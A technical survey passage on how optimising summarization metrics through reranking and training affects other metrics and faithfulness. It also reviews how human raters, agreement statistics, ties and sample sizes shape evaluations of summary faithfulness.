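Researchers compute within-document correlations on summaries that nobody chose for their metric score, so even a perfectly measured correlation would miss some effects of selecting on that score. The metric can be written as $M=rF+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$, where $F$ is faithfulness and $U$ is everything else that affects the score, such as copying, length or a familiar style. With $r=0.3$, picking the summary with the best metric score out of 15 raises faithfulness by 0.52 standard deviations and $U$ by 1.66, so the developer is selecting mostly for things other than faithfulness.

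In the normal model this is harmless, since $U$ and $F$ are independent at every level. That independence may not hold for real summaries. Copying a little more may leave faithfulness unchanged, but ordinary summarizers may almost never write summaries that take whatever the metric rewards to an extreme. Such summaries are too rare in a correlation study to affect the result, yet an optimised summarizer may produce them all the time. Training can go further towards this extreme than reranking, which can only choose from summaries the original model generated.

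A few of SummEval's systems used a ROUGE reward in training, but the published $\tau$ combines them with systems that did not. To test whether a correlation survives optimisation, researchers have to optimise the metric and then score the new summaries another way.

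## How optimising one metric changes the others and the ranking of systems

When a summarizer is optimised for one metric, other metrics usually rise much less, and some fall. If a reranker trained on ROUGE also raises metrics not used in its training, its summaries may have improved more generally. Developers can check this by scoring the new summaries with several metrics, which is easier than running a human evaluation. The experiments below date from 2022 and 2023 and mostly use BART and PEGASUS, two summarizers from around 2020.

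### How SummaReranker chooses a summary

SummaReranker, a system by Ravaut and colleagues, starts from a pool of candidate summaries. The base summarizer generates 15 candidates with each of up to four decoding methods, which turn a model's word probabilities into text. Beam search keeps the most probable partial summaries at each step, and diverse beam search also penalises candidates for repeating each other. The other two methods pick randomly from the more probable words.

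RoBERTa, a language model, then encodes the document and one candidate together as vectors. It can process only 512 tokens, fewer than an average CNN/DailyMail article contains, so it often misses the end of the article and can't check claims that come from there.

For each metric $\mu$, a separate prediction head turns the encoding into a probability $p_\mu(C_i)$ that candidate $C_i$ is the best in the pool on that metric. The training label $y$ is 1 for the best candidate and 0 for any other, and the loss is

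$$-y\log p_\mu(C_i)-(1-y)\log\big(1-p_\mu(C_i)\big)$$

averaged over the metrics. Training uses only two candidates per document, the ones with the highest and lowest total scores. For a new document the system outputs the candidate with the highest summed probability:

$$C^*=\arg\max_{C_i}\sum_{\mu}p_\mu(C_i)$$

The reranker takes the source as input, but its training labels come from comparing candidates with a reference. It therefore learns to select candidates that resemble the reference, and any change in faithfulness is a side effect.

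One of the paper's examples shows that ROUGE and faithfulness can conflict. An article reports that the footballer Angel Di Maria, who wears the number 7 shirt at Manchester United, has a new tattoo of a 7 on his left arm. Of 15 candidate summaries, the one with the highest ROUGE-1 (68.1) wrongly states that he has the club's number 7 shirt on his left arm. The reranker chose a candidate that describes the tattoo correctly but has a ROUGE-1 of 61.7, which counts as an error under its training objective.

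With 15 diverse beam search candidates on CNN/DailyMail, SummaReranker picked the best one 15% of the time, compared with about 7% for a random choice. This low accuracy helps explain why it closed so little of the gap between PEGASUS's usual ROUGE-1 and the oracle score. Enlarging the pool from 30 to 60 candidates slightly lowered the reranker's ROUGE-1, from 47.16 to 47.04.

Averaged over ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, the relative gains were 5.44% on CNN/DailyMail, 1.31% on XSum and 9.34% on Reddit TIFU, a collection of forum posts. The XSum gain came from 15 beam search candidates and became a loss of 0.53% when Ravaut and colleagues added 15 diverse ones.

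### Three metrics, three rankings

Ravaut and colleagues also trained versions of the reranker on different sets of metrics and let each choose from 30 PEGASUS candidates per CNN/DailyMail article. In every column, higher is better:

| Metrics used in training | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual PEGASUS output) | 44.23 | 87.39 | −2.78 |
| ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 47.16 | 87.74 | −2.71 |
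| BERTScore and BARTScore | 45.00 | 87.56 | −2.55 |
| All five | 46.59 | 87.77 | −2.58 |

All three rerankers beat the usual output on all three metrics, but a different reranker scores best on each. The one trained on ROUGE has the highest ROUGE-1, the one trained on all five metrics has the highest BERTScore, and the one trained on BERTScore and BARTScore has the highest BARTScore. Surprisingly, training on BERTScore and BARTScore produced a lower BERTScore than training on ROUGE did.

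Part of this pattern may be noise. BERTScore separates the top two rerankers by only 0.03 points, and Ravaut and colleagues tested significance only against the base model. When they repeated the experiment with BART as the summarizer, BERTScore ranked the three rerankers in the same order as ROUGE-1. But BARTScore again reversed the ROUGE-1 order. The reranker trained on both BERTScore and BARTScore also had the lowest BERTScore again, 0.19 below the one trained on ROUGE (0.18 with PEGASUS).

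This is probably because Ravaut and colleagues trained the reranker on BERTScore and BARTScore together. On PEGASUS's summaries, BERTScore correlates at 0.86 with ROUGE-1 but only 0.68 with BARTScore. A candidate with a high ROUGE score will therefore usually have a high BERTScore too, whereas a compromise between BERTScore and BARTScore may lower BERTScore. They did not test this explanation by training a reranker on BERTScore alone.

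Sul and Choi (2023), in *Balancing Lexical and Semantic Quality in Abstractive Summarization*, generated 16 BART candidates for each CNN/DailyMail article and selected among them using actual metric scores rather than predicted ones. In 52% of cases, the candidate with the best BERTScore was not the one with the best ROUGE. Yet the choice of metric made little difference to the resulting BERTScore. BART's usual output scores 88.12. Always picking the candidate with the best ROUGE raises this to 90.77, and picking by BERTScore raises it to 91.06, so selecting by ROUGE achieves about 90% of the possible gain.

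Trained rerankers make much smaller gains, and whether they improve on the baseline at all can depend on the evaluation metric. In Sul and Choi's results on XSum, three rerankers all raised ROUGE-1 from PEGASUS's 46.8 to between 47.2 and 48.1, but lowered BERTScore from 91.93 to between 91.48 and 91.72.

SummaReranker's BARTScore almost certainly compares summaries with the reference rather than the source, which makes these disagreements less direct evidence about faithfulness. Ravaut and colleagues do not state the direction, but *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022), a later paper by the same researchers, says that its new system compares candidates with the source document, whereas supervised re-ranking uses the target summary. SummaReranker is supervised, though it remains unclear which of the three possible ways of using the reference it chose. The rise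 from −2.78 to −2.55 is therefore probably another gain in similarity to the reference, and none of the figures in the table measures faithfulness.

### Source-based metrics after training on ROUGE

Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022), in *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*, scored SummaReranker's summaries with metrics that use the source. They also trained their own rerankers, each to rank eight candidate summaries from BART in the same order as a chosen metric would.

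Their source-based metrics work in different ways. QuestEval is a question-answering metric that takes its questions from both the document and the summary. CTC consistency estimates, for each token of the summary, how confidently the document supports it, and averages the results. FactCC is a classifier trained on artificial errors, such as swapped names and numbers. These are the results on CNN/DailyMail:

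| System | ROUGE-1 | QuestEval | CTC consistency | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, usual output | 43.64 | 43.28 | 95.01 | 55.68 |
| SummaReranker | 45.07 | 43.61 | 95.07 | 54.50 |
| BRIO | 47.97 | 43.49 | 89.61 | 33.05 |
| Reranker trained on ROUGE-L | 44.90 | 43.60 | 95.01 | 54.95 |
| Reranker trained on QuestEval | 44.07 | 44.27 | 95.71 | 59.23 |
| Reranker trained on CTC consistency and relevance | 43.88 | 43.79 | 96.15 | 61.67 |

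Reranking for ROUGE had almost no effect on the source-based metrics. BRIO, which trains the summarizer to give candidates with higher ROUGE a higher probability, raised ROUGE far more but lowered FactCC by 22.6 points. This fits the expectation that training can change a system's summaries more than reranking can, but BRIO is only one system.

BRIO's summaries may not be as unfaithful as its FactCC score suggests. Automatic checkers often reject supported claims in unfamiliar wording, as Godbole and Jia found for newer metrics, and a summarizer trained to imitate references may well copy less from the article. Ravaut and colleagues found that even SummaReranker tends to choose candidates with more new wording. BRIO's CTC consistency also fell, by 5.4 points, which makes a real loss of faithfulness more likely. People would have to read the summaries to find out how large any loss was.

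The last two rows of the table are more encouraging, since training on either QuestEval or CTC also raised FactCC. Pernes and colleagues suggest that their rerankers may have learned something useful about quality instead of exploiting flaws in one metric. However, some of the agreement between metrics is built in, because CTC relevance is CTC consistency multiplied by a measure of how much of the reference the summary covers. A reranker trained on relevance is therefore also partly trained on consistency.

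On XSum, the gains did not extend to FactCC, which is a more independent check. When Pernes and colleagues used the reranker trained on CTC relevance to choose among PEGASUS candidates, consistency rose from 82.02 to 83.18, but FactCC fell from 24.10 to 22.57.

### X-FACTOR and reranking by seven metrics

In *X-FACTOR*, Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022) ran the most systematic cross-metric experiment. For each XSum article in their test set, they sampled ten PEGASUS summaries at different levels of randomness and picked the best one according to each of seven metrics. They then scored each set of chosen summaries with all seven metrics.

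The metrics were SummaC, CTC, FactCC, BARTScore, an entailment classifier trained on the ANLI dataset, a question-answering metric called Q², and FactGraph, which compares the words of the source and summary as well as graphs of their meaning. Chaudhury and colleagues describe the usual BARTScore as the probability of the reference given the summary, but they say their reranking needs no references, so they presumably used the probability of the summary given the source.

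Reranking by FactCC raised the FactCC score from 32.6 to 45.1 but the FactGraph score only from 19.3 to 20.0. Because the metrics have different scales, the last column below expresses each gain as a percentage of the gain from reranking by that metric directly. For example, reranking by FactGraph raised its own score by 5.9 points, so the 0.7-point gain from reranking by FactCC counts as 12%. The column shows the average of these percentages over the six metrics not used for reranking.

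| Metric used for reranking | Its own score, before and after | Other metrics that rose / fell | Average gain on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 75.9 → 86.8 | 3 / 2 | 9% |
| SummaC | 22.9 → 24.1 | 3 / 2 | 6% |
| Q² | 7.1 → 10.0 | 4 / 2 | 6% |
| BARTScore | 6.3 → 7.6 | 5 / 1 | 19% |
| CTC | 78.6 → 81.9 | 5 / 1 | 15% |
| FactCC | 32.6 → 45.1 | 3 / 2 | 3% |
| FactGraph | 19.3 → 25.2 | 5 / 1 | 17% |

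Optimising one metric generally raised the others, with scores rising in 28 of the 42 comparisons and falling in 11. But the average carry-over was about 11%, and many of the changes were a few tenths of a point. Optimising FactCC produced the largest gain in the metric being optimised but improved the other metrics least. Reranking by CTC lowered FactCC from 32.6 to 29.5.

Gains carried over to other metrics better on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. Chaudhury and colleagues tested SummaC, CTC, FactCC and FactGraph on CNN/DailyMail and found that optimising any one of them raised the other three, by about a third of the possible gain on average. On XSum, the average for the same four metrics was 13%. Summarizers copy more on CNN/DailyMail, and the metrics may agree there because they all give higher scores to candidates that stay close to the article's wording. Alternatively, errors may be easier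 to detect in summaries that copy more.

Chaudhury and colleagues also filtered the training data, keeping only the XSum articles whose reference summaries a metric rated highly, and trained PEGASUS on those. With SummaC as the filter, FactGraph rose from 19.3 to 30.6, a larger gain than from reranking by FactGraph itself. ROUGE-1 fell by six points, which is unsurprising because XSum references often contain unsupported details. With ANLI as the filter, the ANLI score fell from 75.9 to 69.3. Only about 6,500 training examples passed that filter, so the model may have become a worse summarizer overall. As with BERTScore in SummaReranker, training for a metric does not guarantee a higher score on it.

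### How the metrics relate to ROUGE and to human labels

Chaudhury and colleagues measured how each source-based metric correlated with the others among the summaries it selected. On XSum, correlations with ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.18 (FactCC) to 0.21 (BARTScore), with FactGraph at −0.16. On CNN/DailyMail, correlations with the three ROUGE scores were all between −0.04 and 0.10. Source-based metrics mostly correlated more strongly with each other, up to 0.42 on XSum and 0.59 on CNN/DailyMail, although FactCC and CTC were almost uncorrelated on XSum (about 0.02).

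These figures are correlations across documents, with one chosen summary per document, so they don't show how a metric would order two candidate summaries of the same article.

*Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking* shows that favouring summaries similar to the source can raise or lower ROUGE, depending on the references. Its system scores each candidate mainly by similarity to the source, with weights tuned so that the top-scoring candidates resemble a stand-in for the reference, such as the article's first three sentences. When this version chose among 20 ChatGPT summaries per article, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.8 to 42.1 on CNN/DailyMail but fell from 30.5 to 28.0 on XSum. XSum's references often contain material that the article lacks, so choosing summaries closer to the article made them less like the references.

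Chaudhury and colleagues also compared the metrics with existing human labels of faithfulness. They report the AUROC, the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with 0.5 for guessing:

| Metric | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FactGraph | 0.95 |
| SummaC | 0.92 |
| CTC | 0.92 |
| FactCC | 0.84 |
| Q² | 0.83 |
| ANLI | 0.81 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.42 |
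| ROUGE-1 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.37 |

FactGraph had an advantage because its developers trained it on other summaries from the same labelled collection. The test is also easier than reranking for every metric, because it mixes XSum and CNN/DailyMail. XSum summaries contain many more errors, so a metric can do well just by scoring that dataset lower. FactGraph separates the two sharply, giving PEGASUS's summaries an average of 19.3 on XSum and 78.0 on CNN/DailyMail. Mixing the datasets may also explain why ROUGE did worse than guessing. PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 score is higher on XSum (44.1) than on CNN/DailyMail (38.8), so ROUGE could be higher on the less faithful dataset even if it had no relation to faithfulness within either one.

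Most importantly, Chaudhury and colleagues collected no new human ratings of the summaries their rerankers chose. The human labels are for summaries from earlier studies. The agreement on those summaries may not carry over to the chosen ones, since a candidate can rank first because the metric overrated it.

One of their examples may be such a case. PEGASUS's usual summary of an article about South Sudan contained the unsupported claim that the civil war could be the world's worst since the Second World War. The summary selected by reranking with FactCC instead states that the war "has been described as" genocide and ethnic cleansing. Chaudhury and colleagues present this claim as supported, but it arguably isn't, because the passage they print reports only that UN officials think both could happen.

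### Why the optimised metric cannot be the judge

Chaudhury and colleagues disregard each reranker's score on the metric it optimises when they compare systems, because that score is biased. In the normal model of selection, picking the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates raises the optimised metric $M$ by $e_n$ standard deviations, whatever its correlation with faithfulness. For ten independent candidates, $e_n$ is about 1.54. A metric that scored candidates at random would rise by the same amount, with no effect on the summaries' quality. The rise in FactCC from 32.6 to 45.1 therefore shows that PEGASUS's candidates differ in their FactCC scores, but it is not evidence about their faithfulness.

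A held-out metric $H$ avoids this problem because nobody selected for it. Let $r_M$ and $r_H$ be the correlations of the two metrics with faithfulness among candidates for one document. In the same model, the expected gain on the held-out metric is

$$E[H_{\text{chosen}}]=(r_M r_H+c)\,e_n$$

where $c$ is the covariance of the two metrics' errors, meaning the parts of their scores unrelated to faithfulness. If the errors are independent, $c$ is zero and a gain on $H$ is evidence of a gain in faithfulness. For $r_M=0.3$, $r_H=0.5$ and ten candidates, $H$ should rise by 0.23 standard deviations and faithfulness by 0.46.

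Now suppose both metrics also reward copying, so that $c=0.3$. The gain on $H$ becomes 0.69, three times as large, but faithfulness still rises by only 0.46. If $M$ had no relation to faithfulness, $H$ would still rise by 0.46, and the scores alone would not show whether faithfulness had improved.

The formula can also be used to roughly interpret X-FACTOR's results. In this model, the carry-over percentages estimate $r_Mr_H+c$. If all the metrics were equally good and had independent errors, an average of 11% would mean a correlation with faithfulness of about 0.33 among candidates for one XSum article, and 33% would mean about 0.58 on CNN/DailyMail. If the metrics share errors, the true correlations are lower. But the estimates could also be too low, because Chaudhury and colleagues measured gains relative to PEGASUS's usual output, which may have been better than an average sample.

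### Shared training data and shared biases

A held-out metric adds more evidence when its errors differ more from those of the optimised metric. SummaC and ANLI, for instance, are both based on entailment classifiers. Reranking by ANLI achieved 42% of the possible gain on SummaC but had no consistent effect on the other five metrics. This may be because entailment classifiers share some errors.

A metric can also share training data with the summarizers it evaluates. The official BARTScore code, *bart_score.py*, by default loads a BART model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, one of the variants Yuan and colleagues tested. With this default, BARTScore may give high scores to text that resembles what such a model would write.

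SummaReranker's results hint that BARTScore favours BART's summaries, if Ravaut and colleagues used its default model. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's summaries before reranking had a BARTScore of −2.48, better than the −2.55 of PEGASUS's summaries after reranking for BARTScore. Yet before reranking, BART had a lower ROUGE-1 than PEGASUS (43.28 against 44.23). BART's summaries also score higher on BERTScore, so they may really be closer to the references. On XSum, which the default model was not fine-tuned on, PEGASUS scores slightly higher on BARTScore.

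Held-out metrics are still worth computing, especially ones that work differently from the optimised metric and were trained on different data. A sharp fall on one, such as BRIO's on FactCC, shows that the optimisation changed something that did not show up in ROUGE. A rise on several dissimilar metrics is better evidence than a rise on one, but it can't replace human ratings. For example, Pernes and colleagues' reranker beat a rival system on CTC consistency, FactCC and QuestEval (on CNN/DailyMail), but their human judges did not confirm that it was more factually consistent.

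Ravaut and colleagues had people compare the faithfulness of the summaries SummaReranker chose with that of PEGASUS's usual output. Because they compared SummaReranker only with the base model, the results can't show which of the three rerankers in their table is best.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* optimises several metrics at once, which reduces the influence of any single metric's errors. But this leaves fewer metrics for evaluation, and those may share the biases of the metrics used in training.

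The problem is probably worse for current summarizers. When most candidates are already faithful, they differ mainly in length, wording and choice of content, and a metric that responds to any of these will still score one candidate in each pool above the rest. Faithfulness also has little room to improve. If the share of summaries that an automatic checker rates as faithful rises by more than the share that was unfaithful to begin with, at least part of the rise must come from the checker's errors.

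## How people are asked to judge faithfulness

Human raters can settle questions that held-out metrics leave open, but their answers depend on the question asked, the rating scale, the choice of raters and the number of documents. Each of these can create an apparent difference between two summarizers or hide a real one. These choices matter especially for reranking, because the summary that a reranker picks is often nearly identical to the one it replaces.

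### The question and the source

A question about faithfulness has to ask raters to judge the summary against its source. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) counts a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source doesn't state, strongly imply or entail it. Asking which summary is more accurate is looser, since a rater may accept a true statement that the source doesn't support.

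Asking about overall quality is an even worse way to judge faithfulness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected ratings of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models. One group of online workers marked ten kinds of error, and a different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the input lowered it much less, so a summarizer could score higher on overall quality while being less faithful.

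Asking about each error separately helps, but raters don't fully separate them. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a text next to the wrong input. Raters correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the input. A reader who dislikes a summary for one reason may then find other faults in it.

Raters also have to read the source, and there seems to be no good shortcut. Krishna and colleagues altered clauses in 50 of 100 summaries and tested whether highlighting the relevant source sentences helped raters find the errors. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the highlights by hand. Most of the raters they questioned said they needed to read the whole document first.

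### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers usually have several people judge the same items and report how far they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, so most statistics correct for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, the usual form is

$$\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The common statistics differ mainly in how they define chance:

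- Cohen's kappa compares two raters and calculates $p_e$ from how often each of them gave each answer.
- Fleiss' kappa allows more raters and pools their answer frequencies.
- Randolph's kappa assumes that chance would spread answers evenly, so $p_e$ is 0.5 for a yes/no question.
- Gwet's AC1 sets $p_e=2\pi(1-\pi)$ for a yes/no question, where $\pi$ is the share of "yes" answers.
- Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows missing ratings and can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

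The choice of agreement statistic matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose two raters read 100 summaries and each marks five as unfaithful, but only two of those are the same. They agree on 94 summaries. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa are then both 0.37, which looks poor, while Randolph's kappa is 0.88 and AC1 is 0.93. Hosking and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors, which can't be compared directly with a kappa from another study.

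### Whole summaries or single clauses

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers, published between 2018 and 2022, that tested summarizers on datasets with long summaries. Only 44 had people evaluate the long summaries. Of these, 37 asked people to judge the whole summary, while six used smaller units such as sentences. Most covered fewer than 50 summaries, and only 12 reported inter-rater agreement.

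To compare the two approaches, they had raters judge 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, averaging over 200 words each. In one version, three raters scored each whole summary for faithfulness, from 1 to 100 for stories and from 1 to 5 for articles. In the other, three raters answered yes or no for every clause, and the summary's score was the share of clauses that the source supported. The table gives the average standard deviation between raters after conversion to a 100-point scale:

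| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied passages blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement may come from the arithmetic. An average of many yes/no answers varies less than a single score, and if most clauses are supported, the averages also cluster near the top of the scale. But the clause ratings gave more stable correlations with automatic metrics too, and a correlation doesn't depend on the width of the scale. On the biomedical summaries, the average uncertainty in these correlations fell from 0.35 to 0.15.

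Raters agreed fairly well on single clauses. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for biomedical articles. All three raters gave the same answer on 82% of clauses for stories and 74% for biomedical articles, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Both methods ranked the summarizers in the same order.

Checking every clause takes a lot of work, so Krishna and colleagues also tested having raters check a random half. The resulting scores had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, although the spread between raters rose by 30 to 40%. Checking half the clauses suits summaries with many errors, as most had in 2023, but if a summary has only one unsupported clause, a rater will miss it half the time. There is little need to sample clauses for XSum, since its one-sentence summaries contain only two or three.

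### Scores against rankings

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, compared rating scales with best-worst scaling, in which a rater sees several summaries of one document and picks the most and least faithful. They used 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with summaries by four models, and had three crowd workers judge each summary. They also tried a 10-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which raters also rate how large the gap is between the best and worst summaries.

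Agreement on single summaries was measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The ranking of models was assessed with split-half reliability, which divides the ratings into two independent groups and correlates the models' scores between them.

| Method | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Split-half, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
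| Scale of 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On XSum, every rating method ranked the models reliably because the models differed a lot, with averages from 2.79 to 3.43 on the 5-point scale. On CNN/DailyMail, the averages ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02, and the 5-point scale was nearly useless for single summaries. Tang and colleagues suggest that best-worst scaling did better on CNN/DailyMail because it forces raters to choose between summaries they would otherwise both score 5.

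They also asked 43 workers to repeat their ratings a week later. On the 5-point scale, a worker's second rating differed from the first by 0.92 points on average, almost six times the gap between the best and worst model on CNN/DailyMail. A single worker's score is therefore unreliable, but averaging over many ratings removes much of this noise.

The split-half figures are less certain than they look because each is a correlation across only four models, and the alphas are low for all the methods. Still, the results favour direct comparison when summaries are similar, as they usually are in reranking. With two systems, best-worst scaling becomes a side-by-side comparison, which Ravaut and colleagues used to test SummaReranker. Side-by-side comparison also helps because a strict rater is equally strict with both summaries.

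### What to do with ties

Forcing people to choose the more faithful of two summaries is a problem when both are equally faithful. Tang and colleagues avoided the extreme case by leaving out articles for which models had produced identical summaries. A test of a reranker can't leave out such cases without changing the question, because the reranker will often pick the usual output or a candidate that differs from it by a few words that don't affect faithfulness.

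*Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues, 2020) shows how common ties can be. The team trained a corrector to remove factual errors from other systems' summaries. They trained it mostly on reference summaries in which they had swapped a name or other detail for a wrong one from the article. Its edits are about as small as many changes from reranking, although it doesn't optimise a metric. It altered 48.3% of the summaries by BottomUp, an older summarizer, and in 94.4% of those it added three new tokens or fewer.

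Three crowd workers per article then compared the original and corrected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles whose summaries the corrector had changed. Even so, the most common answer was "no difference", at 42.7% of judgements. Workers preferred the corrected version in 42.3% and the original in 15.0%.

Researchers can drop the ties, split them or keep them as a separate outcome. If they drop them, the corrector wins 74% of the remaining judgements. If they split them, counting each tie as half a win for each system, the corrector gets 64%. If they keep them, they can report the shares of wins, losses and ties, or fit a model that predicts ties as well as wins. In the Davidson model, for example, the probabilities that A wins, B wins or the two tie are proportional to $a$, $b$ and $\nu\sqrt{ab}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the systems and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With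 the corrector as A, $a/b$ is 2.8 and $\nu$ is 1.7.

The difference grows if the summaries that the corrector left alone count as ties, as they should if the question is how much it improves BottomUp overall:

| Comparison | Corrected better | No difference | Original better | Corrector's share, ties dropped | Corrector's share, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BottomUp, changed summaries | 42.3% | 42.7% | 15.0% | 74% | 64% |
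| BottomUp, all summaries | 20.4% | 72.3% | 7.2% | 74% | 57% |
| UniLM, changed summaries | 31.2% | 48.4% | 20.4% | 60% | 55% |

When ties are dropped, the corrector's share is 74% whether it changes half of the summaries or one in a hundred, so a reader who sees only that figure could badly overestimate the benefit.

Zhu and colleagues found that correcting UniLM's summaries slightly lowered their score on FactCC, a source-based metric, from 87.2 to 87.0 over the whole test set. Yet raters preferred the corrected version more often than the original.

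Ties also reduce the evidence available for a significance test. The sign test drops them and asks whether the remaining wins are more lopsided than fair coin flips would be. Suppose a study has 50 items with one verdict each, and 20 are ties. Of the other 30, at least 21 must favour the same system for a two-sided $p$ below 0.05:

$$p=2\sum_{k=21}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{30}\approx 0.043$$

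When 20 of 50 comparisons are ties and the researcher drops them, 20 wins out of the remaining 30 give $p = 0.099$. If the researcher instead splits the ties evenly and counts them as real votes, 21 wins become 31 out of 50 and $p$ rises to 0.12, so the better system would need 23 of the 30 to reach $p < 0.05$. If 40 comparisons are ties and the researcher drops them, only ten remain, and the better system must win nine of them.

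Small studies can easily miss moderate improvements. If the new system is truly better in 60% of the cases that are not ties, it will win at least 21 of 30 such cases only about 18% of the time. A non-significant result from 50 items is therefore weak evidence that optimisation did nothing.

### Experts, students and crowd workers

Crowd workers are cheap, but many can't judge faithfulness well. In *LongEval*, Krishna and colleagues altered half of a set of summary clauses so that the source no longer supported them, then asked raters which clauses it did support. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, got 62% right, where guessing would get 50%. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.15. These workers already had good approval records and a special qualification from the platform. Freelancers with professional writing experience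 got 90% right, with a kappa of 0.71. SummEval had shown a similar gap between crowd workers and experts, whose ratings barely correlated.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested crowd workers to find good ones. They started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had over 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Each worker judged three summaries on six yes/no qualities, including faithfulness. The last document contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers, which checked whether workers were reading, and 62 failed. Only 26 workers made no more than one mistake. A longer task of 40 summaries reduced them to 12, or 6% of the original group. The process cost $514, about $43 for each of the 12 workers.

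Agreement was much higher among the workers who passed the screening. On a later task about how much information two summaries share, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the eight selected workers who finished and 0.08 for 276 workers who had passed only the basic filters. It is unclear whether the selected workers were also accurate. On 50 of those questions, their answers had a correlation of just 0.03 with the researchers' own judgements, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. None of the later agreement figures, including these, are for faithfulness.

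Graduate students and researchers, a common compromise, did the rating in 13 of the 44 papers in Krishna and colleagues' survey. Mechanical Turk workers did it in nine, and 11 papers gave no details about their raters. There is little direct evidence on how students compare with the other groups. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. Three language researchers did the longer task in *A Needle in a Haystack*, rating how well a summary captures the important content. The highest Cohen's kappa they reached was 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the best-matched pair of selected workers.

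Experts miss errors too. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, three researchers discussed their labels until they agreed, and found 19 unfaithful summaries that the study's annotators had judged faithful. But the researchers missed 11 that the annotators had caught. Agreement between the two sets of labels was only fair (Cohen's kappa between 0.2 and 0.4).

Since people miss different errors, the rule for combining their answers can change the result. Suppose each of three raters notices a given error 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a faithful summary 5% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote catches 65% of errors and almost never flags a faithful summary. Counting a summary as unfaithful if any rater objects catches 94% of errors but wrongly flags 14% of faithful summaries. When nearly all summaries are faithful, those false alarms would outnumber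 the real errors. Discussion between raters can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it takes more time.

### Spread between raters and uncertainty over documents

More raters make the verdict on each document more reliable, but they do nothing to make the documents more representative. Score each side-by-side judgement as 1 if the new summary is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 for a tie. For document $i$ and rater $j$, write the score as $\mu+d_i+e_{ij}$, where $\mu$ is the true average advantage, $d_i$ is how far this document departs from it and $e_{ij}$ is the rater's own deviation. With $n$ documents and $k$ raters for each, the variance of the average is

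$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nk}$$

The spread between raters estimates only the second term. If three raters agree perfectly on ten documents, for example, an error bar based on their disagreement has zero width, but ten other documents could still give the opposite result.

A more realistic example has 50 documents, three raters, $\sigma_d=0.6$ and $\sigma_e=0.5$. The 95% error bar based on raters alone is ±0.08, while the full error bar is ±0.18. An average advantage of 0.15 would look significant with the rater-only bar but isn't significant with the full one. Going from three raters to 30 shrinks the full error bar only to ±0.17, while going from 50 documents to 100 shrinks it to ±0.13. Once a few competent raters have read each summary, it is usually better to spend the money on more documents.

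Krishna and colleagues computed their error bars by repeatedly resampling the raters who had judged each summary while keeping the summaries fixed, so the error bars reflect only variation between raters. They chose this method to study disagreement between raters, and it works for that purpose. But it doesn't show that clause ratings would let a researcher rank two summarizers from fewer documents.

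Judgements of the same article should not be counted as independent. Zhu and colleagues' percentages for each summarizer come from 300 judgements of only 100 articles. If the answers of raters who read the same article correlate at 0.32, the kappa in their separate test of factual scores, 300 judgements carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. A sign test should use one combined verdict per article.

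### Confident wording

More documents don't help if raters consistently misjudge a certain style. Hosking and colleagues tested whether style affects raters' judgments by instructing language models to write either assertively or cautiously. They generated 1,500 texts for the same three tasks as before and had online workers mark the errors. Because the instructions could also change the actual number of errors, they carefully checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

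Workers found fewer factual errors and fewer misrepresentations of the input than the researchers did. This gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Workers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68.

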